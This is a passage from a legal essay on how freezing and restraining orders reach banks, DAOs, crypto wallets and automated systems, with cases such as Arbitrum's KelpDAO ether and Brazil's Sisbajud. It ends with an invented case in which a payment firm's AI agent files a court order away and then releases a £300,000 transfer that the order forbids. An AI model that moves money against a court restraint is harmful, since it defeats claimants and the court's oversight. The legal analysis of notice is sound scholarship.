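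The lawyers had specified the blockchain address that held the ether, so if the DAO counted as holding it, the notice could take effect even if every delegate believed that North Korea had no right to it. One delegate replied on the forum that a thief does not become the owner of what he steals, and Aave made the same argument in court. This is a strong argument about who should eventually receive the ether, but it does not mean the DAO could ignore the notice in the meantime. The rule gives the true owner some protection by making the creditor liable for damage caused by restraining property that is not the debtor's.

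### Judge Garnett's order

Aave LLC, a company in the Aave group, asked the court on 4 May to cancel the notice. It wanted the families to post a bond of at least $300 million if the notice stayed in force, according to yyctrader in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Judge Margaret Garnett heard argument on 6 May.

On 8 May she modified the notice so that the DAO could vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. As Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026) explained in their amended proposal, the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, and Aave LLC would have to obey the notice as if the families had served it on the company. Arbitrum Foundation's post in *[Constitutional] AIP* quotes her assurance that anyone who started, voted on or took part in the transfer "shall not be in violation of the Restraining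 Notice". She did not decide whether the families or the victims of the theft should get the ether.

The order also made notice much less of a problem. If the ether moved, the court would be dealing with one company that had lawyers, had appeared in court and had agreed to comply, so it would no longer have to ask which of thousands of token holders knew about the restraint.

A binding vote was due to end on 28 May. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists the delays that follow such a vote: eight days on Arbitrum, usually at least a week to pass the result to Ethereum, and three more days there. So the ether could not ordinarily have moved before mid-June. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) reports that Garnett moved the next hearing to 5 June. It is unclear whether she has since decided who is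 entitled to the ether.

The DAO soon faced the problem again when its Security Council froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens in late October 2026, after a theft from the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on returning them to Binance was due to close on 4 December, and that nothing could move for at least 18 days after that. This time the proposal made the transfer conditional on "compliance with any applicable legal restraints". A court in Abu Dhabi had already granted an injunction on 18 November. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December the same court approved a six-week deadline for those holding stolen funds to hand them over, and lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

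### Who had notice?

Besides Gerstein's forum post, the service plan involved mailing copies to the legal entities behind the DAO, members of the Security Council and large token holders, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*. These groups differ in how strong the evidence is that they knew of the notice in early May, and in what they could have done about the ether.

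| | Evidence of knowledge | Power over the ether |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum Foundation | Wrote on the forum that it was aware of the filings and consulting lawyers | Could advise the DAO |
| Security Council | Copies by post; one member criticised the law firm publicly | Could make emergency changes |
| Delegates who discussed the notice | Their own posts | Could vote |
| Other voters | A forum post and news coverage; copies by post for large holders | Could vote |
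| The voting software | None | Would carry out a successful binding vote |

The delegates' replies in *[Constitutional] AIP* are better evidence of notice than the record of service. One delegate abstained in the preliminary vote because of the legal risk, and others asked what the Foundation thought of the notice. None of them could later say they had not heard of it. Neither could Taylor Monahan, the security researcher and Security Council member who criticised the law firm. Her posts do not prove what the other members knew, although it would be surprising if none of them had heard about it.

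It is harder to say what an ordinary voter knew. By about 5 May, more than 1,600 addresses had voted for the release. The vote had opened a day before Gerstein's post, so some voters probably voted before the post appeared. Others may have voted through a website without opening the forum. They would have breached nothing in either case, because a preliminary vote moves no money, but the same uncertainty would have mattered in a binding vote.

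Bankless warned that Security Council members, voters and even token holders might be personally liable if the DAO moved the ether. That may be too broad. The notice was addressed to the DAO, and the court in *Ooki* decided only that token holders could be sued together as a group, not that each is liable for what the others do. A token holder who never voted and did not know of the notice would have a strong defence, because contempt requires at least wilful neglect. The defence would be much weaker for a delegate who had read the notice and cast a decisive vote to move the ether. Garnett expressly protected voters, which suggests that the risk was worth removing but does not show that she thought they would otherwise be in contempt.

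The software did not have notice in any useful sense, because it counts votes and carries out the result regardless of what is posted on a forum. This did not matter, because people had to decide whether to move the ether.

### When people can still stop the transfer

The DAO could comply with the notice by doing nothing, because the ether would stay where it was unless people voted to move it. A bank's payment software, by contrast, makes a scheduled payment unless someone stops it. The DAO also had far more time than Barclays, which had about two hours in 2001. Bankless estimated that Arbitrum's procedure would take another 35 days after the preliminary vote.

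If the binding vote had already passed and the software had been due to release the ether in ten days, the voters could no longer have prevented the transfer by refusing to vote for it, but the Security Council could probably have intervened. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes how the Council did so in October. The Council temporarily changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could move funds out of the thief's address without the thief's keys.

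Section 5222(b) forbids a third party to "make or suffer" a transfer, and to suffer a transfer means to let it happen. If the Council's members had all read the notice and deliberately let the ten days run out, the families could argue that the DAO had suffered the transfer through the only people able to stop it. The members might answer that their powers were for technical emergencies and that the DAO had never asked them to enforce judgments. That answer would be less convincing because the Council had used the same powers to take the ether from the thief.

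A claimant may also be able to check who has this kind of power, because the code of many smart contracts is public. In later replies in *[Constitutional] AIP*, delegates asked for the transfer code to be verified before they voted. One noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated. The difference, worth about a hundred dollars, appeared to cover the network's fee, but the delegate worried about how a court would see it. A claimant's expert could check a contract in the same way for a pause function and the addresses that can use it.

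Some contracts have no such function. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) involved Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of its programs. A federal appeals court held that the government could not block those programs as property under sanctions law, because nobody could own or control them. The case was not about contempt, but it shows how a court might approach software that no one can stop.

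Suppose Hale locked 100 ether in a contract in March, with instructions to send it to his cousin abroad on 1 June. A court freezes his assets on 20 May, and the claimant emails the order to the developer who wrote the contract. If she has no control over the contract, she knows about the order but cannot act on it, and a court could not fairly punish her when the ether leaves. If she kept a key that can pause the contract, the email is worth sending, but an English court might still hesitate to find that she wilfully helped Hale merely by not pausing the contract, since she is not his bank and did not make the payment. The claimant would be safer asking the court for an order that names her and requires her to pause the contract.

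Hale's own position depends more on when he set up the contract. If he did so after learning of the order, he has breached the order, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody could reverse the transfer. If he set up the contract in March, the court would want to know whether he could still cancel it.

### Orders delivered as tokens

A claimant whose cryptocurrency was stolen may know only the thief's wallet address. In October 2024, the *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Motion for Alternative Service* from the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York dealt with defendants named in the case title only as the owners of particular wallets. Some courts have allowed claimants to serve such people by sending a token to the wallet.

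A New York court permitted this in *LCX AG v. Does* in June 2022. Hackers had stolen nearly $8 million from LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein. Its lawyers sent a specially made token to a wallet that held some of the proceeds. The token linked to a web page with the court papers, and the lawyers could record visits to the page. Later that month, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, the High Court in London allowed an Italian businessman to send tokens to two wallets, along with an email. He said people running a fake trading website had defrauded him. Mr Justice Trower thought the tokens would make those people more likely to learn of the order.

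A non-fungible token is one with its own identity, like a numbered ticket. The contract that created it typically records where to find a file with the token's name, picture and description. The claimant's lawyers put the link to the court papers in that file, so the link is usually not stored in the wallet. They then send the token to the wallet's public address, and the owner ordinarily cannot refuse it.

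The blockchain records which token reached which address and when. Anyone can check this record and the sender cannot easily falsify it, so it is better proof of delivery than the photographs of notices on the fence at Kenilworth. But it doesn't show whether anyone saw the token. Many wallet programs hide tokens from unknown senders. Thieves also send tokens containing links to steal from wallets, so security experts advise people not to click such links, and a sensible owner might therefore ignore a genuine court order.

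A recorded visit to the web page is only slightly better evidence. The token is public, so the visitor might be a journalist, a search engine or a curious stranger. The claimant would have a much stronger case if the visitor had emailed the lawyers from an account linked to the wallet, or if the wallet, unused for months, had been emptied two minutes after the visit.

Claimants now use this method on a large scale. In November 2026 Binance obtained a freezing order for $6.5 billion from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre that applies English common law. Halvorsen's *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (2026) reports that Binance served notices on about 26,000 wallet addresses. The addresses were on 11 blockchain networks, according to Radar Digital's *Binance obtains US$ 6.5 billion court order via blockchain* (2026). With that many addresses,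 nobody can assume that a person is monitoring each one.

Automated programs control some wallets. Suppose Hale wrote a trading bot last year and gave it the key to a wallet. The bot checks only prices and its ether balance, so it ignores other tokens. At 10.00 the claimant sends the wallet a token with a link to the freezing order, as the court has allowed. At 10.10, while Hale is asleep, the bot sends 50 ether to an exchange abroad. The transfer looks like defiance because the blockchain shows that the order arrived and that somebody or something with the wallet's key moved the money ten minutes later.

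In England, Hale, like the company with the unread inbox, might be in contempt but would probably face no penalty. If the wallet belonged to a trading firm holding Hale's money, the claimant would need evidence that a person at the firm knew of the order, such as a trader's message telling a colleague to leave the bot running until Hale's money was out.

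## Sisbajud and other systems that send orders to machines

The token that reached Hale's trading bot linked to a document written for people, so the bot could not have carried out the order. A machine-readable order arrives as structured data, so a computer can authenticate it, match it to an account and carry it out. Brazilian judges send banks such orders through Sisbajud, which replaced an older system in September 2020, according to the National Council of Justice (CNJ)'s *Sistema de Busca de Ativos do Poder Judiciário* (2023). The council oversees the administration of Brazil's courts.

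Judges use Sisbajud mainly to collect debts that a court has already recognised. The freeze is simpler than an English one because it blocks a sum of money at a bank, whereas an English order restricts what a person may do with everything they own. The CNJ's *Portaria nº 3, de 14 de outubro de 2024* (2024), amended in August 2025, contains the main rules. The CNJ's *Manual Básico* (2026) adds the timetable and the file formats. The CNJ approved the manual in April 2026, in *Portaria SEP n. 2/2026, de 8 de abril de 2026* (2026), and gave institutions 18 months from publication to adapt, so some of the functions it describes do not work yet.

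### From the judge's screen to the bank

A judge, or an adviser the judge has authorised, fills in an online form with the court, the case number, the creditor's name and the amount. The form identifies the debtor by taxpayer number, which has 11 digits for an individual and 14 characters for a company. The first eight characters of a company's number cover all its branches. The system rejects invalid numbers. If the number is valid, it displays the holder's name so the judge can check it before sending the order.

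The judge can limit the freeze to one bank, branch or account, and can decide whether it covers accounts that receive salaries. If the judge names no bank, Sisbajud checks a central bank register of account holders and sends the order only to the institutions where the person has an account.

Each freeze order reaches the bank as a 684-character line of text in which every item has a fixed position. The debtor's taxpayer number occupies positions 159 to 172, and the amount, in hundredths of a real, occupies 230 to 248. The line has a field for the creditor's name but none for the debtor's, because the regulation requires banks to search by number. Such a search would have found Michael Campion however his name was spelled.

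Sisbajud sends the orders out in batches twice each working day.

| Judge files the order | Banks receive it | Banks mark the accounts by | Banks reply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 13.00 | 13.00 | 15.00 | 19.00 the same day |
| Between 13.00 and 20.00 | 20.00 | 22.00 | 12.00 the next working day |

Marking an account stops money from leaving it and holds money that comes in. If Barclays had been given a two-hour limit in 2001, the limit would have expired about three minutes after Brightstar's money went out and about 22 minutes before Doveblue's did. Sending orders in batches also adds a delay. If a judge files an order at 20.30 on a Friday, the banks do not receive it until 13.00 on Monday.

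The manual and the regulation are not fully consistent. The manual gives a bank two hours to mark the accounts, but the regulation forbids any debit from the time the bank receives the order until it replies, unless it has already frozen the full amount. Suppose a file arrives at 13.00, the debtor's transfer leaves at 14.00 and the bank marks the account at 14.30. The bank has met the manual's deadline but allowed a debit that the regulation forbids. It would be sensible to read the two hours as time to act, since a computer cannot carry out an order before processing the file. A creditor might answer that a bank able to block an account in seconds should not take an hour and a half.

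### The reply

The bank answers with a code. Code 00 means the debtor is not a customer or has only inactive accounts, 01 that the bank has frozen the whole amount, 02 that there was no money, and 03 that there was only enough for part of the amount. Every answer must also give the date and time the bank carried out the order, in a field that can record microseconds.

A bank that does not answer in time is recorded as a "non-response". It must explain the failure to the court the next day or risk a fine, which under Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure can reach 20 per cent of the value of the case. The CNJ must also publish each institution's non-response rate every month.

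A bank may have frozen the money even if its reply is missing. Sisbajud rejects an entire reply file if the file's structure contains an error, so a bank could block every account correctly and still be listed as not having replied. The CNJ warns judges not to draw conclusions from a missing reply and lets them repeat the order. The repeated order keeps its original number, but a two-digit counter goes up and a one-letter field shows whether the judge is repeating the order or cancelling it. This lets the bank's computer distinguish a request for a report on the first freeze from an order for a second one.

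### Repeated freezes and excess freezes

An ordinary Sisbajud order reaches only the money available when the bank carries it out, which the CNJ calls a "photograph". A debtor paid on the 5th of the month can escape an order that arrives on the 4th. Judges have dealt with this by using a function nicknamed *teimosinha* (roughly "little stubborn one"), which automatically reissues the order for up to 30 days.

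The CNJ plans to replace it with a "permanent" order lasting up to a year. The bank would monitor the accounts and freeze each new deposit until the full amount was frozen, the order expired or the judge cancelled it. In June 2026 the CNJ's president, Edson Fachin, signed an agreement with financial institutions to improve the system, as Justiça em Foco's *Ministro Fachin assina acordo com instituições financeiras para aperfeiçoar Sisbajud* (2026) reported. Press reports differ on when the changes reach customers. In September, TARDE's *Justiça libera bloqueio de contas no Nubank, Itaú, BB, Caixa e XP* (2026) described faster freezes as already in force, but in November aRede's *Bloqueio judicial de contas* (2026) still described the update's changes as promised.

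A permanent order, which lasts a year, is much harsher than a one-time order, which reaches only the money in the account at that moment. If a man owes R$20,000 and receives R$3,000 a month in an ordinary account, the one-time order costs him at most one month's money. The permanent order would take every deposit for six months and most of the seventh, unless he persuaded the judge that the law protects his income.

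Excess freezes can occur when a judge does not specify a bank, because each banking group then receives an order for the full amount and cannot see what the others have frozen. A debtor who owes R$10,000 and has R$10,000 at each of three unrelated banks can therefore have R$30,000 frozen. Companies and individuals can reduce this risk by registering a single account for freezes, which Sisbajud then uses by default.

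Article 854 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure gives the judge 24 hours from the banks' replies to order the release of any excess, and gives the bank another 24 hours to release it. In Sisbajud, the judge opens the answered order and enters the amount to release. A bank that freezes more than the court ordered, or misses its 24-hour deadline, must compensate the debtor. An English bank, by contrast, does not have to compensate a claimant if it carelessly lets frozen money be paid out. A Brazilian bank might therefore take particular care over releases, and an English bank less care over freezes, though the risk of contempt and its regulator give the English bank other reasons to be careful.

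In other respects, it is easier to freeze money than to release it. Court officers can send freeze orders through Sisbajud but have no power to lift them. The CNJ gives judges five working days to move frozen money to a court account. Every six months it sends the courts a report on money that has been neither moved nor released, which suggests that judges sometimes forget about it. Banks may ignore sums of R$50 or less, which avoids pointlessly freezing a few reais to cover a large debt.

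### Cryptocurrency exchanges

Brazil has been building a similar electronic channel between its courts and cryptocurrency exchanges. The CNJ's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica n. 133/2024* (2024) committed the CNJ and the trade association ABCripto to developing it. CriptoNoticias reports that, while the CNJ was still working on the channel, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice allowed a creditor's search to extend to exchanges, which let judges write to them about a debtor's balance and have it frozen.

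The CNJ announced the CriptoJud system in August 2025. Silva and Soares (2026) describe it as a way to send orders to find and freeze cryptocurrency held at Brazilian exchanges, and as a significant advance on the fragmented arrangements before it. A lawyer quoted by Cointelegraph, apparently discussing the same system, said that in practice it was still only a channel for messages and could not itself freeze anything. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a court can send an order electronically to an exchange whose staff then have to block the account by hand. An electronic order still gives better notice than a letter, since the exchange cannot easily deny receiving it. The system does not reach coins that a debtor keeps in a private wallet.

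### Other electronic channels

Under section 5222(g) of New York's procedural rules, a creditor can serve a restraining notice on a third party electronically only if that party has agreed in writing. A bank that receives thousands of notices a year has good reason to agree, because its computer can then search for all the debtors at once. A small company or a DAO has probably never been asked to agree.

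American bankruptcy courts put more pressure on large creditors. A central noticing office sends out the courts' notices, and a creditor that receives more than 100 paper notices in a month can be moved to electronic delivery unless it has filed its own address. The first notice to creditors normally includes the debtor's full social security number, which a creditor's software can match more reliably than a name. Under Bankruptcy Rule 9036, electronic notice is complete when sent, but has no effect if the sender learns that it did not arrive, as when an email bounces. The rule does not settle the case of an email that arrives but goes unread.

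The European Account Preservation Order is closer to an English freezing order because a creditor can obtain it before judgment and without warning the debtor. It is available in every European Union country except Denmark. It is issued on standard forms, which are easier to process than a judge's own prose but are not necessarily structured data. The bank must carry out the order "without delay" and normally declare what it has frozen by the end of the third working day afterwards. If the order does not identify an account with certainty and the bank cannot obtain the number from the authorities, the bank must not carry it out.

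That last rule shifts the risk of poor identification from the bank to the creditor. An English bank that receives an order against "M. Hale" risks both helping the right Hale evade it and freezing the wrong Hale's account. Under the European rule, a creditor who supplies poor details gets no freeze. The creditor must also request the release of any excess amount frozen within three working days of learning about it, whereas in Brazil the judge is supposed to order the release without being asked.

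### Sanctions lists and Apple's capital letters

Governments take the opposite approach with sanctions. The United States Treasury publishes a list of sanctioned people instead of sending an order to each bank that holds their money. The list binds every American person and company once it is published, and each firm has to find out whether any of its customers are on it. A firm can be liable for a civil penalty even if it never knew it was dealing with a listed person.

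Apple paid $466,912 in November 2019 to settle a case of this kind. According to the enforcement notice from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, the office added SIS, a Slovenian app developer that had an agreement with Apple, to its sanctions list in February 2015. Apple checked its developers against the list the same day, but its software did not recognise the upper-case "SIS DOO" in Apple's records and the lower-case "SIS d.o.o." on the list as the same name ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple then made 47 payments connected with SIS's apps, and found the problem about two years later, after improving its software.

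A program can avoid this particular mistake by converting both names to lower case and removing the spaces and punctuation:

SIS DOO → sisdoo

SIS d.o.o. → sisdoo

Apple also had SIS's address, which matched the one on the list, and the name of its owner, whom the Treasury had also listed. But Apple's records described the owner as an "account administrator", and at that time Apple screened only people recorded as developers, so better spelling rules would not have found the owner.

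Looser matching produces the opposite error. The credit agency TransUnion sold reports that flagged possible matches with the same list, comparing only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his report wrongly suggested that he might be a listed terrorist or drug trafficker. TransUnion had his date of birth and could have used it to rule him out. His class action on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts on their files reached the US Supreme Court as *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could sue over the false alerts.

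Publishing a list is fast and inexpensive for the government, but thousands of firms must then each match it against their own customers. This would be a poor model for freezing orders. An English county court judgment creditor cannot reasonably expect every payment company in the country to screen its customers for one disputed debt, and a freezing order often has to stay secret until the banks have acted.

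Since June 2022, the British Treasury's sanctions office has been able to impose civil penalties on a firm without proving that it knew, or had reason to suspect, that it was breaching sanctions. A criminal conviction still requires that proof. Parliament could make a similar distinction for freezing orders, imposing a modest civil liability on a bank whose systems miss an order and reserving contempt for people who deliberately help the respondent breach one.

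### Stablecoins and the duty to be able to freeze

An electronic order is useless against software that cannot stop a payment. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, addresses this for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. An issuer may operate under the Act only if it has "the technological capability to comply" with lawful orders and complies with them. The main provisions take effect by 18 January 2027.

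An issuer covered by the Act could not use the payment company's defence from the earlier example, that its staff had no means of blocking an account. An issuer without those means would be breaking the law before any order arrived, and a claimant would not need to prove why the designers had left the block out.

The definition of a lawful order is narrow. The order must be "final and valid", come from a court or federal agency under federal law, and require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its coins. It must also identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity. A New York lawyer's restraining notice, issued under state law, may not qualify, and an English freezing order would not qualify by itself. It is unclear whether "final" excludes a temporary order that a judge expects to reconsider in two weeks. The issuer might still have to obey such orders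 under other law, and once it has built a freezing function, it can hardly claim that it was unable to comply.

Existing functions are also crude. The contract behind USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, lets its issuer block an address so that no USDC can enter or leave it. If Hale has $3 million at an address and a court orders $2 million frozen, blocking the address freezes all $3 million. The Act does not say when an issuer has notice of an order or whose knowledge counts, which leaves both questions to the courts.

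### Writing a £1.8 million freeze as data

Suppose an English judge freezes Hale's assets up to £1.8 million for two weeks and lets him spend £1,000 a week on ordinary living expenses. England has no equivalent of Sisbajud, but a version of the order written for his bank's computer might contain the following.

| Part of the order | What the court sends | What the bank's computer does |
|---|---|---|
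| Authentication | The court's digital signature | Rejects the order if the signature does not match the court's published key |
| Unique identifiers | Order 2026-0417, version 1; Hale's date of birth; sort code and account number | Finds the account; ignores a second copy of version 1 |
| Scope and amount | Hold up to £1,800,000 | Blocks payments that would take the balance below the held sum |
| Start and end | From receipt on 7 December 2026 to 23.59 on 21 December | Applies the block and warns staff before it ends |
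| Exceptions | Up to £1,000 in any seven days, from this account only | Keeps a running total and lets those payments through |
| Acknowledgement | A request for three times: received, matched and blocked | Returns each time, or a reason for failure |
| Correction | A later version, or a release of a stated sum | Replaces version 1 or frees the money |

Identifying an account holder is harder in Britain than in Brazil, where banks have a taxpayer number for every account holder. British banks do not hold a National Insurance number for everyone with a current account, so the court would need Hale's account number, or enough other details to distinguish him from others with the same name. Limited companies are easier to identify because each has a registration number.

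The amount looks like the simplest item in the table and is one of the most awkward. Under a typical English order limited to assets in England and Wales, Hale may make a payment P if

V − P ≥ £1,800,000,

where V is the value of everything he owns there, free of other people's claims. His bank knows only its own balances. Suppose he has £1.5 million at one bank and £1 million at another, and nothing else. He should be free to spend £700,000. If each bank's computer holds up to £1.8 million, however, the two together freeze the entire £2.5 million. A central system could add up the replies and release the difference within minutes, as long as Hale's other property was also in bank accounts. No message to a bank can put a current value on his house or his half-share in a racehorse.

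A program can enforce a weekly allowance because it is a number, but it cannot work out which payments are "ordinary living expenses". If £900 goes to a garage, the program cannot determine whether Hale is repairing the family car or paying a friend to hide money. The English model order does not require the bank to ask what the money is for, so the computer can allow £1,000 a week without judging how it is used, and Hale remains responsible for spending it properly. Without the words "from this account only", he could draw £1,000 from each of his banks.

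Under American law, the government puts a code in electronic payments of pensions and other federal benefits. A bank that receives a garnishment order searches for that code and automatically protects up to two months' worth of those deposits, so no one at the bank has to consider what the money is for. Brazil's choice to spare salary accounts is less precise because it protects a type of account rather than the wages themselves. Wages that have moved into an ordinary account are no longer spared automatically, and their owner has to ask the judge to free them.

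Other parts of an English order cannot be encoded at all. Hale may deal with assets in "the ordinary and proper course of business". A program could compare a new payment with his past ones, but if he has been defrauding people for years, his usual payments may be improper. The order may also cover assets that he controls in someone else's name, and an account number does not show that control. The parties can often agree in writing to relax the order, so the computer may block a payment that both sides' lawyers approved the previous evening.

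Even the end date requires a choice between letting the block expire automatically and keeping it until someone cancels it. If the judge extends the freeze at 16.00 on 21 December and the court's message goes out the next morning, a block that expires at midnight gives Hale several hours to empty the account. A block that stays until someone cancels it could hold his money for years if the order is forgotten. A short grace period after the end date, with an automatic query to the court, would be a reasonable compromise.

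The court should therefore encode a simple block and send the full order with it for staff to read. The computer would stop large payments at once, and staff would deal with the racehorse.

### A record of receipt instead of proof of knowledge

A system like this changes what a claimant has to prove. If the order reached the bank's computer at 10.00 and the money left at 10.40, a court applying a receipt rule would compare those times with the permitted delay. It would not need to find the compliance officer who read the order, or decide whether to combine one employee's knowledge with another's act. The Brazilian regulation broadly works this way, since a bank's duty starts when it receives the file, and failing to reply does not excuse the bank.

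The rule depends on having one agreed channel. Brazilian judges must use Sisbajud to freeze money at institutions authorised by the central bank, with limited exceptions for urgent cases and technical problems. They must give reasons for going outside it. A bank there therefore has good reason to build its systems around the official file. In England, a claimant can still notify a bank by fax, email or telephone, and the bank has to take each of these seriously.

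A record of receipt would not by itself prove contempt in England, because it does not show that anyone at the bank meant the order to fail, but in some cases it would be strong evidence. If the log showed that the computer had blocked Hale's account at 10.02 and an employee had removed the block at 10.30, the employee could hardly claim to have missed the order. The log would help the bank if it showed that the computer had rejected the message because of a stray character. Brazilian institutions do not have to process a file that does not match the published layout.

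The claimant would also find out sooner when an order has failed to get through. An email to a legal department may go unanswered until Monday, but if the system hasn't acknowledged the order within ten minutes, the claimant's lawyers know to call the bank. Once they have called, a person at the bank knows about the order too.

### Freezing the wrong money

The same speed makes mistakes and fraud more serious. A computer will normally carry out any correctly formatted order, even one a thief sent using a judge's password, whereas a clerk who receives a strange letter on court paper may call the court before acting. The Sisbajud record for a freeze has no field for the judge's signature, and the field for the judge's name always contains the same words, "JUIZ DE DIREITO" (judge of law). Banks rely on the security of the judge's login and the channel that delivers the file.

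That security has limits. In July 2025 somebody gained improper access through Sisbajud to data on 46.9 million Pix keys, the identifiers Brazilians use for instant payments. According to Itabira Online, the keys belonged to about 11 million people, and the data included names, taxpayer numbers and account numbers. That breach leaked information and involved no forged freeze, but two years earlier a hacker had put a false arrest warrant for a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, into another of the CNJ's systems. Forged orders are therefore a realistic danger. The CNJ tells a bank that suspects one to contact the court and Sisbajud's managing committee outside the system, which is sensible because an intruder might be reading messages inside it.

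A signature made with a key that only the court holds would protect against forged files, but someone with a stolen login could still get the court's server to sign an order. For freezes above a certain sum, the court could require a second judge or official to confirm the order before it goes out, which would add a few minutes.

Accurate identification doesn't help someone whose number the judge entered by mistake, such as a debtor's former business partner. The screen would show the partner's name, but a tired official might click past it. The partner would probably learn of the freeze when a card was declined, and the bank would have done exactly what the court's message required.

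## An order sent to a company's AI agent: a worked case

Sisbajud delivers orders through a channel that banks built to receive them. Most payment firms have no such channel, so a claimant in a hurry may email an order to whatever address is on the firm's website. At some firms, an AI agent reads that mailbox before any employee does.

No court in England or the United States appears to have decided whether a company has notice of an order that only its AI agent has read. Brown, in the Capconvert case, had read the order himself. This section therefore applies the existing rules to an invented case.

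Fellgate is an imaginary payment firm in London. Its AI agent reads the support inbox, answers customers and releases their transfers. Hale, a customer, has £400,000 there and no other assets. A judge freezes his assets up to £500,000, and at 12.33 the claimant's lawyers email the order to Fellgate. At 14.30 the agent releases £300,000 to a company abroad, as Hale had requested that morning. The payment breaches the order. The delay between the email and the payment is the same as in the Brightstar payments at Barclays.

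Fellgate might be a third party that only holds Hale's money, or it might be a respondent. In the second situation, the claimant is suing Fellgate too, the order forbids Fellgate itself to make the payment, and the court has allowed service by email. The table gives the likely answers in England for five versions of the case.

| What happened before 14.30 | Fellgate as third party | What would change that answer | Fellgate as respondent |
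|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent saw the order | Not in contempt (fairly sure) | A manager set up the inbox to keep orders away from staff | Probably in contempt, without a penalty (unsure) |
| Only a lawyer saw it | Not in contempt (fairly sure) | The lawyer knew the payment was due and let it go | In contempt (fairly sure) |
| A clerk flagged the account, but the agent did not check | Not in contempt (fairly sure) | A manager knew the agent skipped flags and preferred it that way | In contempt (fairly sure) |
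| The agent lost the instruction to stop | Not in contempt (very sure) | The officer learned of the failure in time and did nothing | In contempt, with a lighter penalty (fairly sure) |
| The agent could not tell if the order was genuine | Not in contempt (fairly sure) | An employee suspected it was genuine and avoided checking | Probably in contempt, with little or no penalty (unsure) |

An American federal court would probably not hold Fellgate in contempt as a third party in any of the five versions, because releasing one routine transfer is unlikely to count as active concert with Hale. The American rules are more useful for deciding whether Fellgate had notice.

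### Only the agent saw the order

In the first version, the agent opened the email at 12.34, labelled it "legal document, account holder Hale" and put it in a queue for staff to read the next morning.

American law would be fairly clear if a human support clerk had done this. Judges often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under section 1.04(4), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. Under section 5.02, a notification to an agent is notice to the principal (here, the employer) if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. Section 5.03 also treats the principal as having notice of any fact the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

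A support clerk may have no authority to accept court papers, so the claimant might fail under section 5.02. Section 5.03 would be easier to satisfy, because a clerk who releases transfers needs to know which ones a court has forbidden.

Neither section applies directly to an AI agent, because it is software and an agent in law must be a person. According to a law review abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement treats programs as "mere instrumentalities" of whoever uses them. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

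Fellgate could argue that software has no knowledge for section 5.03 to impute. The claimant could reply that if the program is only a tool, an email that reaches it has reached Fellgate, just as a letter delivered to its office would. That is a good argument that the order was delivered, but delivery alone does not give anyone knowledge of what the order says.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, separates delivery from knowledge in the same way. Under section 15(e), as Massachusetts enacted it, an electronic record is received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". But the Act covers transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and Fellgate has no agreement with the claimant. A related federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, expressly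 excludes court orders from its main rule on electronic records. Section 15(e) is therefore only an analogy, and it would help the claimant prove receipt but not the "actual notice" that Rule 65 requires.

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White have proposed a way to decide when software itself knows something. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, asked both when a program knows a fact and when its principal should be treated as knowing it. As Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, later set out the test, a program knows a fact if and only if:

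1. the fact is true;
2. the program has ready access to the information;
3. the program can use the information to do its job;
4. the program acquired that access by a reliable process.

In Chopra's example, Amazon's website knows a customer's address if the address is correct, the site can find it quickly, the site can use it to send books, and the site's forms recorded it properly. Fellgate's agent would also meet these four conditions. A court had frozen Hale's assets, the order was in the agent's records under his name, the agent could hold a transfer, and it had read the document with software that normally works. If Fellgate had given the agent no way to hold a transfer, the third condition would be doubtful. If a poor scan had turned "Hale" into "Hole", the fourth might fail.

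Chopra and White would treat the program as a legal agent, so that its knowledge could count as Fellgate's. *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations* (Chopra 2012) gives the reason that companies otherwise put up an "automation screen" between themselves and their programs. Google, for example, answered complaints about scanning Gmail messages by pointing out that no human was involved. Fellgate would be giving the same kind of answer if it said that nobody there had read the order.

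There are objections to that second step. One common justification for imputing knowledge is that an agent has a duty to pass on what it learns, so the law presumes that it did. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties American law places on agents, including disclosure and obedience. The test also measures only whether a program could use a piece of information, so it cannot show that anybody chose to defy a court.

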